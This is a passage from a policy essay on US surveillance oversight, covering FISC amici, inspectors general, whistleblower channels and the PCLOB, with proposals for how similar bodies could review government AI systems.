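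A judge can therefore proceed without an amicus in two ways. A judge who thinks an amicus inappropriate has to issue a finding, and the courts publish the number of findings each year. But a judge who decides that the question isn't novel issues nothing, so the decision doesn't appear in the statistics. Patel and Koreh identify three matters that seemed obviously novel or significant and had no amicus. One was the 2016–17 review of Section 702, which ended with the NSA stopping its collection of messages that merely mentioned a target.

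Congress closed part of this gap in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). The court must now appoint an amicus to help it consider any Section 702 certification or procedures, even if they raise no novel legal question. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts quotes the two exceptions, which apply if the court finds that an appointment is "not appropriate" or "likely to result in undue delay".

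The same act narrowed the amicus's role in other ways. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, the court must as far as possible choose people with expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection, which favours former government officials. Goitein (2026), in testimony for the same institute, criticised the act's limits on the issues that amici may address. Both rules have a rationale, since someone who has worked in intelligence can recognise an evasive answer, and a fixed list of questions keeps a case from growing too broad. But an amicus is most useful for raising problems that the judge has missed, which a list written by the judge won't include.

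The amicus also has to work quickly. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) on that year's main Section 702 renewal records that the government filed on 17 January and that the court appointed two lawyers, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, four days later to answer a set of questions. They filed their brief on 11 February, and the government replied on 20 February. RISAA gives the court at most 60 days, so it had to rule by 18 March. Jeffress and Mayo had three weeks to deal with procedures for four agencies, though they already knew some of the issues from a related case. The court also asked them to propose limits that would cure any defects they found. This is sensible because a judge can act on a specific fix more easily than on a general objection.

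### Counting appointments

The courts have published the number of appointments and the names of the amici since 2015. The first report covered less than seven months and listed four appointments of three people. It also listed five findings that an appointment was not appropriate, although in three of those matters the court used its general power to appoint someone anyway. In 2024 the courts made seven appointments of five people and no findings against appointment.

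The seven appointments covered fewer than seven cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts each person separately, and counts the same person again if a case goes to the appeals court. At least two of the seven were for one case, the certification on drug trafficking, for which the court appointed Jeffress and Mayo in December. The FISC received 352 applications that year besides the Section 702 certifications, so it decided nearly all individual requests without an amicus.

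The absence of findings is also weak evidence that the court appointed an amicus wherever one was needed, since a judge who sees no novel question does not have to make a finding. When a judge does make one, the public is largely unable to see the reasons. The reporting law, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *§1873 Annual Reports*, requires the text of each finding to go to four congressional committees, but the public reports need only give the number of findings.

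The prospect of an amicus can also lead the government to drop or change its draft before any appointment, as it did in three matters from 2017. There were no such cases in 2024.

### What amici argued, and what changed

The longest-running dispute concerns FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans. In 2015 Jeffress, as amicus, argued that the FBI had too much freedom to search this data for evidence of ordinary crimes, and suggested requiring agents to justify such searches in writing. Judge Thomas Hogan approved the FBI's procedures but ordered the bureau to report each time its staff reviewed information about an American after a search that wasn't designed to find foreign intelligence. These reports gave the amicus a small, ongoing source of evidence.

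The next year, the appeals court considered devices that record the numbers people dial. These devices can also record digits typed after a call connects, such as a bank password. Marc Zwillinger argued as amicus that the government could not collect digits that were the content of a communication without meeting the higher standard for a wiretap. The court allowed the collection on condition that the government not use the content in investigations.

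Amici had more success in 2018. Congress had just required agencies to record the search terms they used for Americans, but the FBI proposed to keep records that did not separate Americans from foreigners. The amici objected to this and to the lack of written explanations for searches. By then the government had also reported a large number of improper searches. Goitein quotes the court's "serious concern" that FBI staff misunderstood the search standard or were indifferent to it. The Justice Department was checking only a small share of searches, and the court thought many more violations might have gone unnoticed.

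That October, Judge Boasberg ruled that the FBI's record-keeping broke the new law. He also held that the FBI's search and privacy procedures, as its staff applied them, violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The amici had proposed that before staff opened the results of a search for an American, they write down why the search was likely to find foreign intelligence. Boasberg accepted this as a workable remedy.

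The government appealed, and in July 2019 the FISCR upheld the ruling on record-keeping, which was enough to decide the case, and left the constitutional question open. The government then rewrote the procedures to require the FBI to identify search terms for Americans and to record a reason before staff read the results. The FISC approved the new procedures that September.

Practice took much longer to change. According to a 2026 PCLOB staff report, the FBI's written-justification policy dates from 2021. In 2020, according to Goitein, agents ran 141 searches for people who had protested against the police killing of George Floyd, with no information connecting the protesters to foreign intelligence. In March 2022 the government told the court about more than 278,000 improper searches.

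The FBI's compliance later improved. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) cites PCLOB figures showing that 98.5% of FBI searches for Americans complied with the rules, and that the number of such searches fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. By then the Justice Department was auditing every search, as RISAA required, and the FISC credited those audits with part of the improvement. The amici helped to get a rule written, but the FBI followed it much more reliably once the Justice Department was checking every search.

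More recent cases are harder to classify as wins or losses for the government. In July 2024 the court asked amici about NSA searches on people applying to travel to the United States. ODNI (2025) reports that the court found the NSA's revised procedures lawful, which a simple tally would count as a government win. But The Volokh Conspiracy reports that an amicus had warned the court about the danger of revealing Americans' identities, and that this led to limits on sharing their information. The NSA may generally share it only if it is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking and appears to contain significant foreign intelligence. The post's author, who favours the programme, thinks these limits may be "overkill". If the files connected a visa applicant with an American drug smuggler, for example, border officials might need the American's name even if it had little intelligence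 value. The court should be able to revisit privacy protections won by an amicus, because some may turn out to be mistakes.

The court also had amici when it rejected the FBI's classified technique in January 2025 and the privacy procedures for the drug certification the next month. ODNI's public summary of the February ruling does not mention them, so it does not show whether the amici or the judge first noticed the defect in the procedures.

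### How much difference an amicus makes

Patel and Koreh studied the published decisions from the first five years and called the record "mixed at best". The courts mostly rejected the amici's legal arguments. They forced the government to change only when there was overwhelming evidence that it had broken the rules, and even then they mostly imposed fairly modest procedural requirements. Patel and Koreh thought the amici did more to improve openness, because judges had to answer civil liberties arguments and some of those answers became public.

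These results cannot show what an amicus adds, because judges appoint amici in the hardest cases. If the government loses more often when an amicus takes part, its position may have been weaker to begin with. If it still usually wins, the amicus may have been ineffective or may have persuaded the government to drop its worst arguments early. The published cases are also an incomplete record, because some of the court's work remains secret.

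Tracing particular proposals is more informative. The written-justification rule appeared in the amici's arguments before it appeared in the FBI's procedures, and the limits on travel vetting followed an amicus's warning. Both are fair evidence of influence, though a judge might have reached the same results without an amicus. RISAA brought an amicus into every yearly review, which should have made comparison easier, but it also changed the auditing and search rules at the same time. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the amici from the effects of the new rules.

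A body that approves AI systems could do better by assigning an amicus to some cases at random, to test whether having one helps. Suppose it handles 60 routine renewals a year and draws lots to give 30 of them an amicus. Later, auditors who don't know which cases had an amicus find serious faults in three of the 30 systems that had one and nine of the 30 that didn't. This would suggest that an amicus helps. But a gap of that size among 60 cases could still be chance, so the trial would have to run for several years. Novel or dangerous systems should be left out of the trial and always get an amicus.

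### What an amicus cannot do

An amicus sees only part of the file. The 2015 act gave amici the application and other materials that the court considers relevant, and the Brennan Center complains that they still lack full access. The 2019 investigation into the surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, found serious misstatements and omissions in the FBI's applications. An amicus who read only those applications could have challenged the FBI's argument but would have had little chance of finding the contrary evidence in the FBI's files.

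An amicus also has no client and cannot ask the target to explain the evidence. A suspect can tell a defence lawyer that a phone belonged to his brother or that a supposedly secret meeting was a wedding. The lack of such explanations matters less in disputes about the meaning of a statute than in disputes about one person's conduct.

An amicus also cannot appeal. The FISC can itself send a legal question to the appeals court, but only the government has a right to appeal a decision, as it did in 2019 after losing. Over time this skews the law towards the government, because mistaken rulings in its favour are less likely to be reviewed and may stand for years as precedents.

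*United States v. Hasbajrami*, an ordinary criminal case, shows what a full opponent can do. Defence lawyers challenged the government's searches of Section 702 data, and a federal judge in Brooklyn held that such searches generally require a warrant. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says this was the first court to reach that conclusion. FISC judges had repeatedly approved warrantless searches, with and without amici. The result doesn't prove that defence lawyers are more persuasive than amici, since judges differ and an appeal was pending when the service wrote. The defendant gained little anyway, because the judge refused to exclude the evidence. The case began in 2011, so the ruling took well over a decade.

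Congress can also undo a victory in court by changing the law. The FISC and its appeals court ruled that one type of company, which remains secret, did not have to help with Section 702 surveillance. The government then asked Congress to change the definition of which companies must help. According to Goitein, the drafters used broad language to conceal which type of company they meant, and House members saw it three days before voting. Most legislators therefore voted on the change knowing little about the dispute behind it.

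### Attempts to strengthen the role

The most successful attempt was an amendment to a surveillance bill by Mike Lee, a Republican senator, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, which the Senate passed 77 to 19 in May 2020. It would have created a presumption in favour of appointing an amicus in several new kinds of case, including investigations touching political candidates, religious groups or the press, and requests to use a new technology or an existing one in a new way. Amici would also have had wider access to documents and could have asked the court to refer questions to the appeals court. The Justice Department opposed the amended bill, arguing that it would damage surveillance of terrorists and spies. President Trump threatened a veto, the House abandoned its vote, and the amendment never became law.

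John Bates, a former presiding judge of the FISC, told Congress in 2014 that an advocate would be unnecessary in the great majority of cases and could do harm. He said the advocate could not speak to the target or investigate the facts, and that government lawyers might volunteer less information once they faced an opponent. The last objection is serious because the court depends on the government to report its own mistakes. But officials left important facts out of the Page applications even though no opponent was present, and an amicus with access to the agency's file would make the court less dependent on the government's candour. Bates's point that most cases don't need an advocate is a good reason not to appoint one for every routine wiretap, but a much weaker objection to appointing one for programmes that affect hundreds of thousands of people.

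Three bills introduced in 2026 would renew Section 702 with new privacy protections: the Government Surveillance Reform Act, the SAFE Act and the Protect Liberty Act (EPIC, 2026). The 2024 version of the SAFE Act included much of the Lee-Leahy plan. In an analysis opposing the new bills, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) calls the SAFE Act essentially the same proposal that Congress had already rejected, and the Government Surveillance Reform Act a largely repackaged version of an earlier one. Both descriptions of the bills' origins are fair, but a past defeat is little evidence of whether an amicus should be able to ask for an appeal.

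Section 702, the programme's legal basis, lapsed on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that surveillance may continue under existing court orders for up to a year after the court issued them, which lawmakers say was in March. In November, *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026) described a rush to renew Section 702. Unless Congress renews it, the court will have no new certifications for RISAA's presumption to cover. The 2015 rule on novel questions is in a different part of FISA and remains in force.

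### Special advocates in Britain and Canada

In Britain and Canada, the outside lawyer has something closer to a client. In *Chahal* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that a man whom Britain wanted to deport as a security threat had no effective way to contest the secret case against him. The British Parliament responded in 1997 by creating special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person excluded from the hearing. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended the arrangement to civil claims.

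A special advocate may talk freely with the person before reading the secret material, but afterwards generally needs permission to discuss the case, and so may know an allegation without being able to ask the person who might explain it. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), Britain's highest court eased this problem for terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts. It ruled that the suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions, even if the sources stayed secret.

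Canada adopted special advocates in 2008, after its Supreme Court ruled in *Charkaoui* (2007) to strike down the earlier procedure for deporting people on secret evidence. The advocates can challenge the government's claim that information must stay secret, cross-examine its witnesses and, with the judge's permission, use other powers. The restrictions on their talking to the person facing deportation resemble the British ones.

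Both systems usually start after the government has acted against someone, so they could not replace an amicus who reviews an AI system before use. They would suit a later stage. If a model's output contributed to a visa refusal or a place on a watchlist, a special advocate could contest it. The British rule on disclosure would be especially helpful. A person who learns that the case depends on a certain phone number can reply that the number used to belong to someone else, without learning anything about the model.

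Canada also has a case that more closely resembles the approval of AI. In 2016 its Federal Court, with amici taking part, ruled that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had illegally kept data about people who posed no threat. The service had fed this data to an analysis centre for about ten years. The court had approved the warrants that produced the data, but nobody had mentioned the programme in the warrant hearings, so an amicus there could hardly have objected to it. The court learned of the programme only through a report by the service's review body.

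### Contesting an AI system

Lawyers can argue for years about a search rule without knowing what the software does. From 2014, an FBI system had a menu that let staff narrow their results to particular people in a conversation. According to the PCLOB, choosing a name ran a new search, but the system didn't prompt for a reason or record the menu's use. The menu was running throughout the disputes of 2015 and 2018 over how the FBI should justify and record its searches. The Justice Department noticed the possible problem during an office visit in August 2024 and concluded in February 2025 that these were searches under the law. The FBI switched the menu off and rebuilt it. The board thinks the harm was probably minimal, since the results nearly always came from a search the user had already made.

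AI will make such questions more common. According to Blakeway-Phillips's case file, the FISC ruled in April 2024 that a CIA "new capability" for reviewing large volumes of information was not a search under the rules. The capability's details are secret, and nothing public establishes that it uses AI. But a language model that reads a whole database and summarises it would raise the same question, and the safeguards for searches would apply only if this counted as a search.

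The court already has technical experts it could ask. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people, of whom four are technologists: Ben Johnson and Robert T. Lee, designated in 2018, and Wayne Chung and Jason Garman, designated in 2021. Their listed jobs are at security and technology firms, and none has a title in machine learning. None of the four was among the five people the courts appointed in 2024. The two newest members, added in February 2026, are partners at law firms. Judges seem to see the need for technical expertise. Swift reports that Boasberg and another federal judge, Allison Burroughs, agreed at the privacy conference in March that technology was running far ahead of the law.

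For AI, the rule for appointing an amicus should depend on changes to the system as well as on new legal questions. If an agency switches to a worse model under the same written rules, a judge applying the 2015 test could reasonably find no novel question. The Lee-Leahy wording on new technologies and new uses would be a better starting point, but it should also cover new models and large changes in a model's measured errors.

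Each case should have a lawyer and a technical amicus working together, because neither can do the other's job. Suppose an agency wants a model to pick out messages for analysts to read, and reports that it wrongly flags one innocent message in 10,000. The technical amicus asks for the results by language. The model wrongly flagged 500 of the five million innocent test messages, and 400 of those 500 were among the one million messages in Arabic. The error rate is therefore one in 2,500 for Arabic and one in 40,000 for everything else. The lawyer can then argue that the approval should exclude Arabic until the agency fixes the problem, or that a second analyst should check those messages.

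The outside lawyer, or amicus, must be able to request tests, not just comment on the ones the agency chose to run. The approver can refuse a request that is wasteful or dangerous, but should record why. Sixty days may be enough to argue about a document but not to build a fair test set in several languages, so the amicus should start when the agency first drafts its application. The amicus also needs permission to raise faults outside the judge's list of questions, and a way to take a serious disagreement to a second panel. Otherwise only the agency could appeal, and nobody could challenge the approver for leaving out a condition on, for example, the agency's Arabic model.

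## Inspectors general inside the agencies

An inspector general (IG) can open the files behind an FBI surveillance application, while an amicus in the surveillance court can challenge the application but cannot see those files. IGs employ their own auditors and investigators and can start an inquiry without waiting for an application or a complaint. If an agency left test results out of its request for approval of a classified AI system, an IG could read those results and the emails about why the agency omitted them.

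### Powers, and who can block them

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives most IGs the same basic powers. They can see all records that relate to their agency's programmes, subpoena documents from contractors and other outsiders, hire staff and choose what to audit. They report twice a year to the agency head, who must send the report on to Congress. They can also report a serious or flagrant problem immediately, and the agency head then has seven days to send that report to Congress. But an IG can only recommend changes, and the agency may reject them.

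Separate laws give similar powers to the CIA's IG and to the intelligence community IG, whose office Congress created in 2010 to work across all 18 intelligence agencies and offices. The intelligence community IG has a legal right of "direct access" to any information the office needs, however secret. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, says this right is hard to use. The office has no technical connection to most records outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), so it has to ask the other agencies for them. Sometimes it must ask a unit led by the people it is investigating, which the report says creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction". The office faced substantive delays in those six months and issued no subpoenas.

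If the team that runs a model chooses which usage logs to give an investigator, the investigator can't be sure that the worst ones are included.

Agency heads normally may not stop an IG's audit or investigation, but Congress made exceptions for national security. One lets the attorney general block the Justice Department's IG in this way. The three exceptions in the table matter most for military and intelligence AI.

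| Official | When the official may block an inquiry | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary | The inquiry needs access to operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets, and a block is necessary to preserve national security interests | A statement from the IG within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
| CIA director | A block is necessary to protect vital national security interests | The director's reasons within seven days; the IG may add comments |
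| Director of national intelligence | The same as for the CIA director | The same as for the CIA director |

A model that helps pick targets or sort intercepted messages would probably involve secrets of this kind. The committees cannot lift a block, but they can question the official, and Congress can withhold money or change the law. The seven-day rule suits AI much better than the Pentagon's, because after 60 days the agency may have replaced the model that the IG wanted to examine. The CIA director and the director of national intelligence may also classify their reasons, so the public may never learn that they blocked anything.

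### What the Justice Department's IG found in the FBI's files

The best public evidence of what an inspector general (IG) can find comes from the FBI's applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In December 2019, the Justice Department's IG reported on the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, all of which the court had approved. With access to the FBI's own files, the IG found 17 significant errors or omissions, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*.

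The IG then examined whether the Page case was unusual. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the rules that should have prevented such errors. In November 2000 the FISC complained about mistakes in 75 applications, and the next year the FBI adopted the Woods Procedures. An agent must keep a "Woods File" with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. A supervisor reviews the file and signs a form confirming that each statement is accurate.

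The auditors picked 29 applications to monitor or search what FISA calls "U.S. persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, and compared each statement in them with the supporting file. The FBI had made 3,399 such applications between October 2014 and September 2019. The auditors visited eight field offices, which accounted for more than 700 applications, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020).

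The FBI could not find the original file for four of the 29 applications. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25, which averaged about 20 problems each and had as many as about 65.

The IG published these early results on 30 March 2020. Four days later the FISC ordered the government to check the applications and report whether any mistakes had made the court's approvals invalid. FBI lawyers reviewed all 29 applications, and the Justice Department eventually told the court about 209 errors in 27 of them. Of those errors, 162 came from problems the auditors had noticed, and the FBI's lawyers found the rest. Unlike the IG, which could only recommend changes, the court could require the government to answer its questions.

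The department judged four of the 209 errors to be material, meaning they could have influenced the court's decision on probable cause. One application said that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that the target had done so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. Another gave a date for the target's use of a bank account, but some of the evidence was several years older. The department concluded that none of the 209 errors undermined the court's findings of probable cause.

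The final audit, in September 2021, found another 209 statements without proper support in the Woods Files, although the FBI later found support elsewhere. The files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications between January 2015 and March 2020.

The FBI accepted the 2020 findings and said changes its director had already ordered would fix the problems. In 2021 the FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division agreed to all ten of the audit's recommendations, and had already satisfied the IG on five. But they had also played down the errors. According to a press report in the Justice Department's collection, officials told the court that many were typos or similarly small mistakes. The IG replied that some of the government's public statements showed a tolerance for error, although FBI policy requires applications to be "scrupulously accurate".

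The low number of material errors only partly supports the FBI's defence. The Justice Department, which had filed the applications, decided which errors were material, and the IG made no judgement on this. The auditors also did not look for relevant facts that the FBI had left out, a large part of the problem in the Page case. The audit therefore showed that agents often broke the record-keeping rules, but not how often they misled the court by omission.

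Readers also cannot apply the error rate to all 3,399 applications, because the auditors chose their sample by judgement and not at random. An IG who audits AI approvals should include more than 29 randomly chosen cases. If one in ten approvals had a serious fault, a random sample of 29 would contain no faulty approvals about 5% of the time.

The Woods File is worth copying for AI systems. An agency could keep one for each system, with evidence for every claim the agency makes to an approver. For an error rate, the file should hold the test data, the exact version of the model and the results, so that an IG's staff could repeat the test. Signed forms alone would not be enough, since supervisors signed off on Woods Files that contained errors for years.

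### What IGs have published about AI

Inspectors general have published very little about how well defence and intelligence AI works. The Pentagon's inspector general audited the governance and security of the department's AI data in 2020, and in 2022 evaluated how the department managed contracts for Project Maven, the programme that applied AI to drone footage. Both reviews covered how the technology was managed, but not how often the models were wrong.

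The latest public report from the intelligence community's inspector general has one substantive sentence on AI, which says that the office's earlier discussions with Congress about AI use at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) led to several provisions in the 2026 intelligence authorisation act. The inspector general made 30 new recommendations in the six months the report covers, 21 on ODNI's financial statements and nine on the office that keeps ODNI running in an emergency. The report doesn't give the subject of one ongoing "sensitive inspection", so the inspector general may be examining AI in secret.

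The IG told ODNI to compile a complete list of the software it owns for internal use, after outside auditors were unable to give an opinion on its accounts. An agency that cannot list its software for auditors may also have trouble listing its AI models for an overseer.

### How an urgent concern reaches Congress

IGs also depend on employees to tell them where to look. For example, an intelligence analyst may be the first to notice that a model is labelling Americans as foreigners, but cannot lawfully take the evidence to a newspaper. The law provides a way to report an "urgent concern" to Congress. The term includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, but not a disagreement about policy.

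1. The employee submits it to the intelligence community IG. Only current and former employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies may use this route.
2. The IG decides whether the complaint meets the definition of an urgent concern. If it does not, the process ends.
3. The IG has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
4. If it does, the IG sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.
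5. If it does not, the employee may still take it to the committees, but must first tell the IG and get the director's instructions on how to do so securely. The law gives the director no deadline for those instructions.

Seven people tried to use this process between October 2025 and March 2026, and none of their complaints reached Congress, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The inspector general found that three of the complaints were not urgent concerns and that two people were not eligible to file. One person withdrew a complaint, and one case was still open.

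One of the ineligible people had accused a defence contractor of using Top Secret information to make products that it sold to foreign militaries. The IG rejected the filing because the complainant's employer was not part of the intelligence community, and referred the matter to the Pentagon's IG and two law enforcement agencies. An engineer at an AI company that supplies an ordinary military command could be ineligible for the same reason. A channel for AI complaints should therefore cover everyone who works on a classified system, whichever agency or company employs them.

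The director can also delay a complaint that the IG has found credible. In August 2019 the IG sent Joseph Maguire, then acting director, an urgent complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. Maguire missed the seven-day deadline after the Justice Department advised that the complaint did not qualify, and Congress received it only in late September. Trump dismissed the IG, Michael Atkinson, the following April. By law, the IG alone now decides what counts as an urgent concern.

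A dispute that began in 2025 concerned instructions from the director, Tulsi Gabbard. According to the complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026), an intelligence employee first contacted the IG's office in April 2025. The employee alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified intelligence report and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime, both for political purposes. The first allegation was about Gabbard herself, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026).

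On 4 June 2025 the acting IG, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. Two days later the employee asked to go to Congress, and the IG's office asked Gabbard for instructions. On 9 June, after seeing new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible. The employee still had the right to go to Congress, and the IG's office asked for the instructions at least once a month.

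Congress did not see the complaint until 2 February 2026, almost eight months after the employee's request. Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, hand-delivered it to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and of the two intelligence committees. They had to return it after reading it and could not take notes. In a letter to Gabbard on 24 February, released by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), two senior Democrats wrote that they understood the employee still had no instructions. According to the letter, Gabbard had explained that her former acting general counsel never told her she needed to provide any.

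The secrecy problem was real, as Fox told Congress that the underlying intelligence was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern. According to Newsday, he also wrote that he would have judged the complaint non-urgent, but he respected Johnson's decision. Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing and pointed out that the law set no deadline. No public evidence settles whether the allegations were true. Even if Gabbard did nothing wrong, the procedure has a serious flaw because it let the accused person control when Congress could hear the allegations. Another official should give the instructions whenever a complaint concerns the director, and there should be a deadline of a few days.

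Employees who complain also have limited protection. The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that intelligence staff are not covered by the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects most federal employees. They have separate rules against retaliation and can ask the intelligence community IG for a panel to review their agency's decision. In the six months to March 2026, the IG's office closed three such requests and still had 28 under evaluation. It also finished six investigations into alleged retaliation, four of them with case numbers from 2023, and partly upheld one. An engineer who reports a faulty model and suffers retaliation could wait years for a ruling.

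### The dismissals of January 2025

A president may dismiss an IG but must give Congress 30 days' notice. In 2020 Trump dismissed two IGs, telling Congress little more than that he had lost confidence in them, and in 2022 Congress tightened the rule (The Washington Times, 2025). The notice must now include "detailed and case-specific reasons" (statute quoted in Law & Crime).

Congress also restricted who can fill a vacancy temporarily. The IG's deputy normally takes over, and the president can choose a different acting IG only from among senior staff in IG offices. This stops a president from quickly installing a political aide. The restriction does not apply to permanent appointments, which need only the Senate's approval.

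On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 IGs without first giving Congress notice or reasons. According to AccessWDUN (2025), each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and only two cabinet departments kept their IG. One of those dismissed was Robert Storch, the Pentagon's IG, so the department lost its main internal investigator less than six months before it signed contracts with four AI companies.

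Storch and seven others sued. The Justice Department argued that the president could remove IGs "at any time and with no preconditions", because the notice rule and the removal power are in separate sentences of the law (AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*). In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes said it was obvious that Trump had broken the law, but refused to reinstate anyone.

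Reyes's reasoning shows why the notice rule is weak. A court normally orders reinstatement only to prevent harm that money can't repair, and she held that losing 30 days in office was not such a harm (Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)). Trump could have given proper notice and dismissed the IGs again a month later. This reasoning counts only the IGs' own loss, but the public also lost a month in which Congress could have asked why the IGs were going and what they were investigating.

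Reyes postponed deciding whether the IGs could have other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court ruled in a related case. In June 2026 the justices held that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*, 2026). The following month Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for a ruling without a trial (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth*). Eighteen months after the dismissals, the IGs had won a finding that the president broke the law, but no remedy.

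Notice is also of little use if Congress ignores it. The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026) reported in November that Congress had given the intelligence agencies little scrutiny in the first two years of Trump's term. House Democrats plan to investigate alleged retaliatory firings at the agencies, among other things.

A government can weaken an IG without dismissing anyone. In May 2025 Gabbard placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the intelligence community IG's office, where he still reported to her. Her press secretary said he had been sent there as part of the transition team and had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization". If so, Gabbard had reason to want it investigated, but an adviser who answered to her was a poor choice to do it. People with complaints about Gabbard could reasonably wonder whether Kirk would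 see their complaints.

New appointees can raise the same doubt. Fox had been an aide to Gabbard before the Senate confirmed him as IG in October 2025. Cheryl Mason, the new IG at the Department of Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary (Katz (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*). Neither appointment proves bias, and experience inside an agency can help an IG find things. A waiting period of a few years between working for an agency head and investigating that person would still be a sensible rule for an AI overseer.

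Funding and staffing are harder to trace. In 2025, the administration put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates inspectors general across the government, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). The intelligence community's inspector general reports that hiring slightly outpaced departures in the six months to March 2026, but also mentions "critical staffing challenges" in its legal office. Further staffing details appear only in the classified version of its report.

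### Control by the president and the fear of dismissal

Rogers (2026), in *The executive branch needs an executive*, argues that accountability requires letting presidents choose their own officials, because voters can fire a president but not a commissioner. Rogers was writing about the commissioners who run independent agencies, and the argument is weaker for IGs because they do not set policy or give orders. A president can carry out an entire programme while an IG criticises it. Presidents do need a way to remove an IG who is lazy, dishonest or partisan, but the 2022 law already allows this, requiring only that they write down the reason and wait a month.

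The opposing argument is that an IG who can be fired for an unwelcome report will write fewer of them. This is plausible but hard to prove, because an IG who quietly avoids a subject leaves no evidence. According to Katz, who gives the best available figures, IGs at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than they averaged in the same months from 2020 to 2024.

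Fear of dismissal is only one possible cause of the decline. The period began with a 43-day government shutdown, which would have delayed reports under any IG. New IGs also change priorities, and offices that lose experienced leaders work more slowly even if nobody is afraid. These causes are hard to separate by comparing the departments that lost their IGs with those that did not, because only two cabinet departments kept theirs.

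The figures also don't show which subjects the IGs dropped. An office could replace a difficult audit of a targeting model with an easy audit of travel expenses and still publish as many reports as before. Each IG could give Congress a classified list of planned AI reviews at the start of the year, and later explain every review that the office delayed, narrowed or cancelled. If reviews of the most sensitive systems kept disappearing from the list after a dismissal, that would be much stronger evidence of deterrence than a fall in the total number of reports.

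The intelligence community inspector general's hotline received 318 complaints in the six months to March 2026, up from 116 in the same months three years earlier. Almost a third came from members of the public, and only 31 came from people at the NSA and the CIA. The total is therefore weak evidence that staff inside the most secretive agencies trust the hotline.

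## A review board and its quorum

An inspector general's office has one head, so a president who replaces that person can influence every inquiry there. A board divides the work among several members from different parties, whose terms end in different years. The PCLOB, which reviews counterterrorism programs, has produced some of the most detailed public accounts of government surveillance, but it has lacked a quorum for almost half the time since its present charter took effect.

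### Design and powers

The commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks recommended an oversight board. Congress created one inside the Executive Office of the President in 2004 and rebuilt it as an independent agency in 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* traces this history. The board has a full-time chair and four part-time members. The president nominates all five, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

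Terms last six years and end in different years, so the whole board does not turn over at once. Each seat's term runs on fixed dates, so anyone who joins late serves only the remainder, and a slow confirmation brings the next vacancy closer. In October 2018, for example, the Senate confirmed Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, for a term that ended the following January (Dissent, 2018, *Senate confirms PCLOB members ahead of Privacy Shield second-annual review*). He later received a full term.

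Members and cleared staff can read classified files and interview officials. If an agency unreasonably refuses to help, the board can complain to the agency's head, who must provide access. A majority of the board can ask the attorney general to subpoena evidence held outside the government, such as test results from a company that supplies an AI model. The board can use what it learns only to advise the president and agencies, report to Congress, and publish as much as secrecy permits.

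The board's remit is also narrower than an inspector general's. It reviews action against terrorism, and in 2015 Congress barred it from accessing information about covert action. It could examine a model that ranks names for a terrorist watchlist, but not one that tracks a rival navy's submarines.

### Four periods without a quorum

The table uses the service dates in PCLOB's *Board Members*. It starts on 30 January 2008, when the 2007 law took effect, and runs to 5 December 2026, with lengths rounded to whole months.

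| Period | Members in office | Cause | Months | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to August 2012 | None | The new law ended the old members' terms, and the Senate confirmed no successors | 54 | 24% |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | Two, then one | The chair left in 2016 and three more members followed, with no replacements | 21 | 9% |
| July 2021 to February 2022 | Two | The chair and another member left before their terms ended | 7 | 3% |
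| January 2025 onwards | One | President Trump dismissed three members, and one seat was already empty | 22 | 10% |
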